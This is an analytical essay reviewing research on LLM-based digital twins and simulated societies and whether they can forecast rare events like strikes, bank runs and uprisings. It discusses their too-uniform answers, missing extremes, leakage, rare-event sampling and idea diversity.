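The interview agents beat the most common answer by up to 13 points, while the twins in Peng's studies could not beat the average. The most likely explanation is that the interviews were more closely related to the questions the agents had to answer. Park's team estimates that a participant's interview states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that he probably has no boss. Most of the questions in Peng's studies were only distantly related to anything in the twins' files. Ahn's team found the same pattern within Toubia's data, where the twins did much better on ten questions about policy than on the rest.

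Park's study also tested agents on five games with real money at stake, including one in which a player receives a sum and decides how much to share. Agents built from interviews or surveys predicted people's choices no more accurately than agents built from demographic facts, and no agent beat a rule that predicts the average choice for everyone. Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and those of their interview agents was 0.11. The participants weren't very consistent themselves, with a correlation of 0.44 between their own choices two weeks apart.

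Joining an illegal strike has consequences for the person who does it, so it is more like the games than like a survey question. Most people have also never faced that choice, so an interview is unlikely to contain the answer or much evidence for inferring it. This is an argument by analogy, and sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from facing the police. But to predict who would strike, the agents would have to do better on this harder choice than they do on the games.

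The twins may be least accurate for the people who matter most in such cases. Peng's team found the twins more accurate for people with moderate political views and religious attendance, and for those with more money and education. Correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where one answer makes a person look good.

The twins also gave more sensible answers than the people they were modelled on. They answered factual questions almost perfectly, trusted other people more, and were less worried about algorithms in hiring. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six language models on Toubia's data, including a question on whether to refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse. The paper reports the twins' refusal rate for five of the models, and it ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 per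 cent. A health ministry that tested a vaccination campaign on these twins would have expected very little resistance.

Zhang and Ma also used survey data from successive waves of the Covid pandemic to see whether agents keep up with events. Telling the agents the date and what was happening that month did not consistently make them more accurate.

### Too many typical people

A simulation doesn't always need to match individuals. If it contains the right number of militants, it may not matter which agents are militant. But most simulated populations don't get even these group numbers right, because their members are too much alike.

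In Peng's studies, the standard deviation of answers was smaller across the twins than across the people for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn's team found that the standard deviation of simulated answers was typically about 60 per cent of the human one in Peng's and Toubia's data, and about half in a collection of 210 experiments. A single agent's answers can also vary too little from question to question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models fill in a workplace questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. The standard deviation within one person's answers averaged 1.19 for the real employees and 0.79 for the simulated ones.

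*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a previously unpublished 2010 South Korean experiment on instant noodles, so the models had almost certainly not read the results. Shoppers saw offers such as coupons and free gifts, then said whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packets. The best models reproduced the choice of brand very well under all 12 offers. None got the number of packets right, and a rule that ignored the offer and always predicted the overall human distribution came more than twice as close as the best model. Four of the ten models predicted that every shopper would buy every time.

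The review by Wu's team illustrates the pattern with a guessing game in which each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. People's guesses cluster at 33, 50 and 66, with many others scattered in between. Agents running on GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, picked the three popular numbers and far fewer of the rest.

Few researchers check for this problem. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with human data, and all fourteen compared averages. Nine checked the variance, and seven of those found it too low. Of the other two, one measured variance only to test the simulation's robustness, without comparing it with real data. Several of the studies that didn't check the variance were about markets or opinion polarisation, where the outcome depends on differences between people. The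 sample is small and the reviewers chose it partly by citation count, so the fractions don't describe the whole field. Wu and colleagues advise claiming only broad patterns of group behaviour when the variance is too low.

### Why the typical answer wins

Language models are trained to give a high probability to the word that comes next in a text. Wu and colleagues argue that this training favours mainstream expressions over marginal ones and leaves the model with an "average persona".

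That can't be the whole explanation. If 5 per cent of dockworkers in the training text call for sabotage, the model gets its best score by giving sabotage a probability of 5 per cent, not zero. But the model also has to learn which dockworkers those are, and the training text has few examples of rare views. Without enough examples, the model falls back on what dockworkers in general would say.

Companies then train their models further to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters rarely prefer reckless or badly informed ones. Ahn's results offer slight evidence that this training reduces the spread of agents' answers. The one data set where the agents' spread was close to the human one came from GPT-3, which predates the standard use of such training. But that data set covers only a few questions. Park's team also found that GPT-4o, which had this training, lost little spread when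 it knew only demographic facts, while the newer Opus 5.5 lost a lot.

Many users set a number called the temperature, *T*, below 1 to make the output more predictable, which also makes rare answers rarer. The program replaces each probability *p* with one proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Peng's team used a temperature of 0.7 in its main test. At that setting, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent, against 99 per cent for the alternative, comes up about 0.14 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 dockworkers, the expected number of saboteurs falls from ten to between one and two, and at a temperature of zero it falls to none.

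A further cause would remain even with a perfect model. Someone who has to guess the heights of strangers from their sex alone will do best by guessing about 1.78 metres for every man and 1.65 for every woman. Each guess is sensible, and the resulting population contains nobody who is two metres tall. In general, a real answer is the best guess plus whatever the guesser couldn't know, and the two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. It follows that

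standard deviation of the best guesses = *r* × standard deviation of the people

where *r* is the correlation between guesses and people. With the twins' correlation of 0.20, the best possible guesses would have only a fifth of the human spread. A modeller who wants each agent to be the best guess about one person is therefore asking for a population that is too uniform.

### Putting the variety back

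Better information about each person helps with both problems. In Park's study, agents given demographic facts showed 70 per cent of the human standard deviation, and agents given interviews and surveys showed 87 per cent. The team also fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model on other participants' interviews and their answers to the same questions it would be tested on. That raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent and the spread to 90 per cent of the human figure. In the money games, however, the same model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

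Fine-tuning has not carried over well to new questions. Ahn's team examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6 per cent of the differences between people in those experiments, but only 0.7 per cent in 40 new ones. A second version explained 1.8 per cent in the new experiments, but an ordinary model without fine-tuning also did better than the first version. These results matter for forecasting uprisings because an uprising always differs from the experiments used for fine-tuning.

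Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried telling language models to be less biased and showing them examples of real people's answers, but neither closed the gap on the Lithuanian questionnaire. Their best language model did about as well overall as a statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers. Moon's team got worse distributions when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

Researchers can also stretch the agents' answers afterwards to match the human distribution. When Zhang and Ma did this, the agents' correlation with the individual people fell. The formula for best guesses explains why, since the stretching adds random variation, which is wrong about individuals. A forecaster may accept this loss, because estimating the odds that a crowd will riot requires a realistic mix of people but not an accurate match to each person.

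The most promising method is to ask the model what percentage of people with a given background would choose each answer, instead of having it answer as one person. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this on four models in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, comparing the results with the General Social Survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. Their measure of the gap between two distributions runs from 0 (identical) to 1. On the General Social Survey, the gap was between 0.056 and 0.090 when the models gave single answers, and between 0.011 and 0.023 when they stated percentages. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a gap of 0.09 means the model's split is about 83 to 17, and a gap of 0.011 means it is about 62 to 38.

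The stated percentages were close on the whole, though an error of 12 points is enough to get the winner of most elections wrong. A modeller could draw each agent's answer at random according to these percentages, which would restore much of the lost variety. However, the American survey is public, and the models may have been trained on some of its results. There is no published survey of how the port's crane operators respond to the dismissal of a foreman, so the percentages may be less accurate for them.

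Having the overall percentages also didn't help the models predict individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people who share traits such as age, sex and education. No model beat the table on the American survey, and on the international one all four models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table.

The models exaggerated how much people's backgrounds shape their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the differences in how much Americans trust banks, but they explained about 67 per cent of the differences in one model's answers. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the news release on Peng's paper, describes the same fault as answering like an average woman instead of a particular one. A simulated population with this fault can have the right total number of radicals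 but put them all in one group. A union that used it to find its most militant members would often look in the wrong group. In Chen's tests, the models misidentified the most extreme group in at least half of the cases.

### The missing tail

When agents vary less than real people, their average can still be about right, but far too few of them are at the extremes. Suppose that willingness to defy the authorities follows a normal distribution, and that the agents have the right average but only half the human standard deviation. Someone two human standard deviations above the average is then four agent standard deviations above it. About 22,750 in a million real people are at least that willing, compared with about 32 in a million agents.

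The same calculation for some of the measured spreads, and for people still further out, gives these numbers per million.

| Spread compared with people | Beyond 2 human standard deviations | Beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (real people) | 22,750 | 1,350 |
| 87% (Park's best-informed agents) | 10,800 | 280 |
| 70% (Park's agents with demographic facts) | 2,100 | 9 |
| 50% | 32 | 0.001 |

Even the best of these agent populations has only half as many unusual people as the human population, and a fifth as many very unusual ones. In a town of 100,000 agents that vary half as much as people do, about three would count as unusual, compared with more than 2,000 in the real town. If a protest needs a few people who will act first whatever others do, as in Granovetter's crowd model, it may never start in the simulated town.

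A modeller can't repair this by multiplying the tail by some factor, because the right factor depends heavily on the spread. When the agents' spread falls from 87 to 70 per cent of the real population's, the number of agents beyond three standard deviations falls thirtyfold. To choose the factor, the modeller would have to measure the real population's spread on the relevant trait, and would then no longer need the agents to supply that spread.

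These figures are only illustrative. Real attitudes may not follow a normal distribution, survey scales have upper and lower limits, and the spreads in the table come from ordinary survey questions rather than measures of defiance. If the real distribution has a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the agents would miss even more people.

Even a simulated population with the right number of people at the extreme would not show who will act. Many people who tell a survey that they would defy the government stay home on the day, and some who seem ordinary take part. A survey of East German border guards in October 1989 might well have rated Harald Jäger, who opened the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin that November, as about average in his willingness to defy the government.

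## Extreme events inside simulated societies

If a simulated population has too few people at the extremes, the modeller can add some by hand and see how the others react. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called EXAM. It has 104 agents in a network, each with about six neighbours, and in most experiments five of the agents are extremists.

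An extremist's prompt describes a position, instructs the agent never to change it, and fixes each of its survey answers at the lowest or highest point on a seven-point scale. The other 99 agents have ordinary personas. In each round, they read whatever reaches them through the network, answer the same questions, and write a diary entry that goes into their next prompt. A run lasts at most five rounds. Each published figure is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

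In the election scenario, the extremists fanatically support an outsider candidate and insist that the vote is rigged. Chen, Xie and colleagues measured drift, or how far the population's average answer moved towards the extremists' answers.

| Base model | Drift after one round | Final drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.85 | +2.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +2.84 | +2.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +2.89 | +2.86 |
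| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.53 | +0.90 |

The starting answers were on average about 4.1 points away from the extremists' answers, and the populations running on three of the base models moved about 70 per cent of that distance. The Claude agents moved nearly as far in the first round, then mostly went back. The team found no refusals or safety warnings that could explain the difference. All four models used the same personas, network and questions, but no human group took part, so nobody can tell which of these electorates is realistic.

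The result was stranger in the financial crisis scenario, where one extremist had nearly as much effect as ten. Agents read about mortgage defaults and hidden bank losses while extremists urged everyone to withdraw their money. The average intention to withdraw rose from 4.1 to 6.3 with one extremist and to 6.4 with ten.

One alarmist may be enough to cause panic, since a message can travel through the whole network, but the ordinary agents might also have panicked without any extremists. The starting figures come from a single survey taken before the agents interacted, and the team did not run the crisis with interaction and no extremists. One extremist and ten gave nearly the same result, as would be expected if the news alone caused most of the panic.

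The third scenario, about an epidemic, lacks the same comparison as the first two, but the fourth includes it. Agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The extremists always defected. With GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate was 95 per cent without extremists and 83 per cent with them. Five agents that never cooperate would alone lower the rate to about 91 per cent, so the other eight percentage points come from ordinary agents that stopped cooperating.

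A few stubborn agents can change how the others behave in a simulation. But the modeller decides before the run whether to include such agents and how many, so the simulation doesn't predict whether such people will turn up in a real town, or in what numbers. Chen, Xie and colleagues describe their agents as only approximate proxies for people and leave causal claims about real societies to future work.

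### Who caused the crash

Extreme events also occur in simulations where nobody has added an extremist agent. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei et al., 2026) examines runs that ended in an extreme event and traces the event back to single actions. The simulations were an economy of ten agents that work and spend, a stock market with ten traders, and a social network with 20 users. An extreme event occurs when risk crosses a threshold. In the economy and the market, risk is a running average of the error in predicting the next inflation figure or market return from the latest one. In the social network, it is the variance of the users' beliefs.

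The team divided the responsibility using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose that traders A, B and C all sell on the same day and the market falls by 9 points. A researcher can rerun the day with some of the traders doing nothing instead of selling. The market falls by 2 points if only A sells, by 6 if only A and B sell, and by 2 if only A and C sell. If A doesn't sell, it doesn't fall at all.

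Blaming each trader for the amount the market would not have fallen without them assigns too much blame in total. Removing A shrinks the fall by 9 points, removing B by 7 and removing C by 3, which adds up to 19 points for a fall of 9. The Shapley value avoids this by starting from a day with no sales and restoring them one at a time, in every possible order. Each trader's score is the average amount that their sale adds to the fall.

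| Order of restoring the sales | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The scores add up to 9. Tang's team scored each action separately. A typical market run has about 270 actions, far too many to try every order, so they sampled 1,000 random orders.

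They then checked the scores by replacing the ten riskiest actions in each run with safe ones. In the market, this cut the final risk by 51 to 78 per cent, depending on the base model, while replacing ten random actions cut it by at most 8 per cent. The effect was weaker in the other two simulations, and with one base model the risk in the simulated economy hardly changed.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and close to 1 if one agent contributes everything. The coefficient averaged between 0.43 and 0.61 in the economy and the market, and between 0.33 and 0.40 in the social network.

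Those figures are less dramatic than the conclusion. If five of ten agents contributed equally to the risk and the other five contributed nothing, the Gini coefficient would be 0.5. Contributions drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero would give about 0.4. Risk is somewhat more concentrated than that in the economy and the market, but not in the social network.

The results also depend on human decisions. Experts set the threshold for "extreme" and chose the safe actions. In the economy, for example, the safe action is to work and spend at a fixed rate of 80 per cent, and a different choice would change every score. In the social network, the modellers wrote the formulas for how beliefs change. In their model, users with extreme beliefs post more and are harder to persuade, and likes strengthen whatever a user already believes, so the formulas make polarisation more likely.

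For each setting, the team kept five runs in which the extreme event happened. This is a sensible way to study causes, and it could show someone testing a market's rules for weak points which trades to worry about. But it can't show how often the event happens, even in the simulation.

### One agent in 48, or two thirds of them

Neither of these studies has a human experiment to compare its extremes with. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a much simpler game that researchers have also run with human players. The program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each names a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. An agent sees only its own last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention the population.

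With all four base models tested, the whole population settled on one letter. The team then added committed agents, which always named a different letter, to see how many it would take to overturn the convention. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent is enough. Among the agents, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the base model and on which letter the population had started with. The lowest share, 2 per cent, was one agent in a population of 48. With another base model, some populations abandoned their convention without any committed agents.

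In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on the model Llama 3.1 had no measurable preference at first, but by their third encounter 56 per cent chose M. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this shift, which arose because they reacted to failure differently depending on which letter they had tried first. Agents that failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. The difference grew as the agents met one another, until most populations settled on M. A simulated population could therefore pass every questionnaire test and still behave unlike people once its members interact.

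Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed conventions. The agents may be repeating published results from the models' training text, a problem called leakage that could also affect simulations of Schelling's segregation model. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the setup was familiar. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would end up on one choice.

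In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked the models how many players there were, and every answer was two. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players would stick with its first successful letter, so different pairs in a population would stick with different letters and the group would never agree. They also point out that an agent replaying a known ending would have no reason to give up a settled convention just because a few others kept naming another letter. They accept that leakage is a real danger in some other games. In the ultimatum game, where one player offers another a share of some money, most models' answers cited published research as the basis for their choices.

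The reply is convincing about the overturned conventions. If the agents had been copying the human experiments, the share needed would have been near 25 per cent with every base model. But the objection is stronger for famous kinds of event. A base model's training data probably includes hundreds of accounts of bank runs and revolutions, but few of crises that ended without one. The model may therefore steer a simulated crisis towards a run or a revolution.

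The choice of base model is a problem for forecasters even without leakage. Forecasting an uprising requires numbers like the size of the minority that can overturn a convention, and changing the base model can change that size by a factor of 30. Flint Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and they write that using them that way would require additional care.

### Counting runs instead of agents

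*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether agents can still count as separate observations after they have talked to one another. If they cannot, a simulation with a million agents provides fewer than a million independent observations.

In one experiment, eight copies of one model each received a private document arguing for one of two ways to divide a budget. In some runs the copies then discussed the budget for 30 rounds, and in others they did not talk. Every copy took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to the budget, before and after the run. The copies that had talked changed their answers more, by an extra 0.917 points in one scenario and 0.912 in the other. These figures are totals over five personality traits, or about 0.18 points per trait.

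Much of the drift seems to come from having a long history in the prompt, whoever wrote it, so conversation may not be the main reason. In further runs, each copy wrote a similar amount of text alone. The extra change was 0.688 and 0.713 points, about three quarters as much as with a partner, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. This is another reason to want a version of the EXAM crisis without extremists.

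Eight agents could also all change their answers without influencing one another, so a change in answers doesn't by itself show a loss of independence. The correlation between agents in the same run is more direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues estimate it at between −0.08 and 0.13 in their four main comparisons, so it was not always present. At the highest value, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. If the same correlation held among 1,000 agents, they would provide about as much as eight independent ones, by the formula for correlated averages in the discussion of psychohistory.

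Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting population as one observation, which is the safe practice because the correlation is hard to know in advance. By that count, the million-agent run of OASIS is one observation, each EXAM result rests on three observations, and each of Tang's results rests on five.

Three runs provide very little evidence about rare outcomes. Even an outcome with a 63 per cent chance of occurring in each run would be missing from all three about one time in twenty. Li and Tao (2026) write in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that much of the literature presents a few chosen transcripts or runs and does little to measure how much results vary between runs.

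### A frequency is not yet a probability

Even with enough runs, a simulated frequency inherits any error in the modeller's choice of base model, personas, network and number of rounds.

The letter game shows how much a simulated frequency can depend on one of these choices, the base model. A committed minority of 10 per cent would overturn the convention in nearly every run with the least resistant base model tested, and in almost none with the most resistant. Running several base models helps by revealing the disagreement, but their average is a sound probability only if the modeller knows how much to trust each one.

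When extremists are written into a simulation by hand, a forecast also requires an estimate of how common such people are in the real world. Suppose a bank run happens in 30 per cent of simulations with a determined alarmist and in 1 per cent of those without one. If 2 per cent of real towns have such a person, the probability of a bank run in a randomly chosen town is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 1, or about 1.6 per cent. The simulations provide the 30 and 1 per cent figures, but the 2 per cent has to come from real-world records, and there are none for a leader like Asimov's Mule.

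Most simulations of this kind also don't specify how much real time each step represents. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment that rebuilds a classic model of how new products spread. The original model moves forward a year at a time. In the new version, a single conversation between an enthusiast and a traditionalist has to represent everything that might change their minds in a year. Letting them talk at a natural pace would produce enormous amounts of text, most of it trivial. EXAM has the same problem, because nothing specifies whether a round lasts an hour or a month. A forecast needs a date, so someone has to decide how many rounds represent the time until then.

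Li and Tao add that the rules of the simulated world can matter more than the agents. Who sees which message, who acts first and what everyone knows at the start can all decide the outcome, though modellers often treat them as technical details. At the port, a program that lets the apprentices answer before the crane operators could produce a walkout that the reverse order would prevent.

Weather forecasters turn the share of runs that predict rain into a reliable probability of rain. They can do this because they compare their forecasts with the weather every day and correct the errors. If it rains on 40 per cent of the days when half the runs predicted rain, they can learn to forecast a 40 per cent chance when half the runs predict it. Elections and product launches might eventually provide enough cases for such a correction, but revolutions are too rare to do so while any one base model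 is in use.

Comparisons between simulations are often more reliable than a frequency taken from one simulation, because errors that affect both sides equally cancel out. In the election scenario, results shifted towards the extremists with all four base models, but the size of the shift, which a probability estimate depends on, varied threefold.

### The price of a rare outcome

Even the frequency in the simulation is expensive to measure when the outcome is rare. If an outcome has probability *p* in each run and the modeller makes *n* independent runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

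relative error = √[(1 − *p*) / (*p* × *n*)]

Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 10 per cent takes *n* = 99,900 runs. The outcome occurs in about 100 of them, give or take ten. In a simulation the size of EXAM, with 104 agents and five rounds, each run takes 520 agent turns.

| Probability of the outcome | Runs needed for a 10% error | Agent turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 470,000 |
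| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 5.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 | 52 million |

At a tenth of a US cent per turn, the last row would cost about $52,000, which a government or a large company could easily afford. Larger populations soon make this many runs impossible. The million-agent OASIS run took up to a week, so 100,000 such runs on the same machines could take more than 1,900 years. More runs also reduce only the error from random draws, not an error in the base model that all the runs share.

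Engineers who study rare failures use a method called importance splitting, which takes less computation and works when the rare event builds up through less rare stages. Suppose one in ten port simulations reaches 50 strike pledges, one in ten of those reaches 200, and one in ten of those reaches 500, which counts as a walkout. The modeller starts 2,700 runs and stops each one that reaches 50 pledges. About 270 do. The program saves their complete state, including every agent's memory, and starts 2,700 new runs from the saved states with fresh random draws. It repeats this at 200 pledges.

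Multiplying the three shares gives 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. If the copies behave like independent runs, this takes 8,100 partial runs instead of 99,900 complete ones for the same error. Copies of one run share a past, so the reduction in runs is smaller. Another version of the method copies a promising run immediately and reduces the weight of its results. In a coin-toss example from *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), the program counts each success as one seventh to make up for the copying.

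Researchers have begun to use such methods on language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies one to text written by a single model. With ordinary sampling, it might take a million attempts to find enough examples of an answer that appears once in 100,000. Simulated societies are a natural next step because a program can save and copy their state, which is mostly text and numbers.

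The modeller needs a good measure of how close a run is to the rare event, and finding one is notoriously hard. The number of pledges may be a poor choice. Forty pledges from workers at the same gate could be closer to a walkout than 90 scattered around the port, and a program that counts only pledges would copy the wrong runs. The method's efficiency also depends strongly on where the modeller puts the stages, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026).

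Sudden events are harder still. Climate scientists use splitting to study extremely hot seasons, which build up over weeks from a series of moderately hot spells. But *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) explains that if an event is too short, the copies don't have time to diverge before it ends. The method might suit a revolution that grows over thirteen Mondays, but the program would have very little to split in one that depends on a single television broadcast.

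*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how likely a rare event is from exploring what it looks like. Splitting may be more useful for exploring than for estimating. A modeller who doesn't believe the 1 in 1,000 estimate would still have a few hundred detailed simulated histories of how a walkout could develop, and an employer or a union could check whether the early steps in any of them have already happened.

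Those histories can contain only what the base model can produce. Splitting makes rare behaviour easier to find, but the population it searches varies too little, and the program can't copy an action that no agent takes. If the agent playing Harald Jäger answers "wait for orders" every time, the gate stays shut in every copy.

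## Whether simulated populations can produce innovation

On 30 December 1936, car workers in Flint, Michigan, stopped work but stayed inside the plants. General Motors couldn't replace them while they sat beside the machines, and it recognised their union after 44 days. Sit-down strikes spread to hundreds of American workplaces in 1937.

People call three different things innovation, but only the third would be a forecast. Suppose nobody at the port has heard of a sit-down strike, and the outcome of the coming dispute depends on whether a dockworker thinks of occupying the cranes. First, a language model might invent this tactic when asked for ideas. Second, a simulated population might produce as wide a range of tactics as the real port would, including the sit-down. Third, a simulation might predict that the sit-down, and none of the other tactics, will appear and spread.

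### AI systems make discoveries

In late 2026, clear evidence emerged from mathematics and computer science that language models can do more than recombine what people have already written. This counts against a common objection to simulated societies, that nothing new could happen in one.

Early in November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis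 Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that a proof-checking program had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. Later that month, in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson described a new algorithm that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had just published. It solves a problem that had been open for decades: finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

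The models can't have copied these results from their training text, because nobody had found them before. If the results count as recombinations of known ideas, so does most human mathematics. The general objection therefore fails, and a model prompted for unusual ways to shut down a port might well list occupying the cranes.

A narrower objection still stands. Madden (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that a model playing a farmer or a voter imitates what such a person might say, using traces in its training text. When it predicts people's attitudes correctly, it is interpolating, which means estimating an unknown value from known ones around it. For example, a model that has read what dockworkers say about walkouts and what students say about occupying buildings can make a reasonable guess at what dockworkers would think of occupying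 a crane. Madden accepts that this may be good enough for subjects that people have written about a lot.

The mathematical discoveries don't answer this objection. A theorem follows from its premises, so a system can find a proof by reasoning, and a proof-checking program can confirm it. Reasoning alone can't establish how many dockworkers would spend a night in a crane, because that depends on the particular dockworkers. Their attitudes may also change during the dispute. Many American workers presumably viewed sit-down strikes more favorably after General Motors gave in, and nothing written before 1937 could record that change.

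Even by interpolating, language models can sometimes predict the results of experiments they haven't seen, and Madden cites research in which GPT-4 often did so more reliably than human experts. The objection is therefore weak for a slightly unusual tactic and gets stronger the less the tactic resembles anything in the training text.

Madden also describes a problem with feeding a model's output back into it. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that when a model generates a series of data points, each conditioned on the earlier ones, its predictions drift even though no new information has been added. A simulated debate about an unfamiliar tactic consists largely of text that the model generated and then takes as input.

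### How many different ideas a population has

A new tactic needs only one person to think of it. If each of 1,000 real dockworkers independently has a 1 in 500 chance of thinking of the sit-down, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one will. If each of 1,000 simulated dockworkers has a 1 in 5,000 chance, that falls to 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether agents have fewer unusual ideas than people, which is a separate question from the low variance of their survey answers.

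Early evidence came from people who wrote with help from language models. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser compared writers who had help from GPT-4 with writers who worked alone. According to *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), the assisted writers' stories were more creative but also more like one another.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, then measured sameness in the models themselves. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. A program converted each response into numbers representing its meaning and scored pairs for similarity, with 1 for identical texts and about 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 responses to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses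 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a web page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two responses to the same request share a subject and a style, so they get a high score even if their ideas differ. When they compared only responses with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang's data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

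The best-known example in Jiang's study was a request for a metaphor about time. In a new test with 15 models, Schaeffer's team found that 80.5 per cent of responses compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Jiang's study had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

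Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. The models' individual answers were at least as original as the people's, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were, even when the comparison included only one model from each company.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, came closest to testing a simulated population. They asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors, then built a persona for every participant from facts such as age, education and first language. Three models wrote metaphors as these personas, and the best recovered 75.3 per cent of the diversity found in metaphors by people who had written without AI. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group,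 including the people who had taken their ideas from an AI.

Dong and Yakura also tried to make the simulations more varied. Personas of non-native speakers became more diverse when they wrote in their own languages first, as the real people had, but they were still less diverse than the real people. Raising the temperature helped only up to a point, and at a temperature of 2, about one word in seven of one model's output was gibberish.

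The best evidence on the other side comes from Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted each idea by type of exercise, the need it met and the form of the product, then counted the different combinations, rather than relying on similarity scores, which react to wording. For example, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored 0.37.

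| Source of the ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 208 |
| GPT-4o without personas | 89 |
| GPT-4o as well-known fitness entrepreneurs | 164 |
| GPT-4o as ordinary people | 208 |

The ordinary personas came from a large public collection of invented characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They gave each session a different starting point. Deng and colleagues then added a step in which the model listed short titles and revised them to differ more from one another before writing out the ideas. With both methods, the model's ideas were more diverse than people's.

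Newer models may need such help even more. The first ideas from groups of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, compared with about nine for GPT-4o without personas and about four for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mixing personas also raised diversity in eight of nine combinations of model and task in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026). For advertising slogans, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.67 to 0.96, where 1 means parity with people. The prompts in *IDEAFix* (2026) made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered together.

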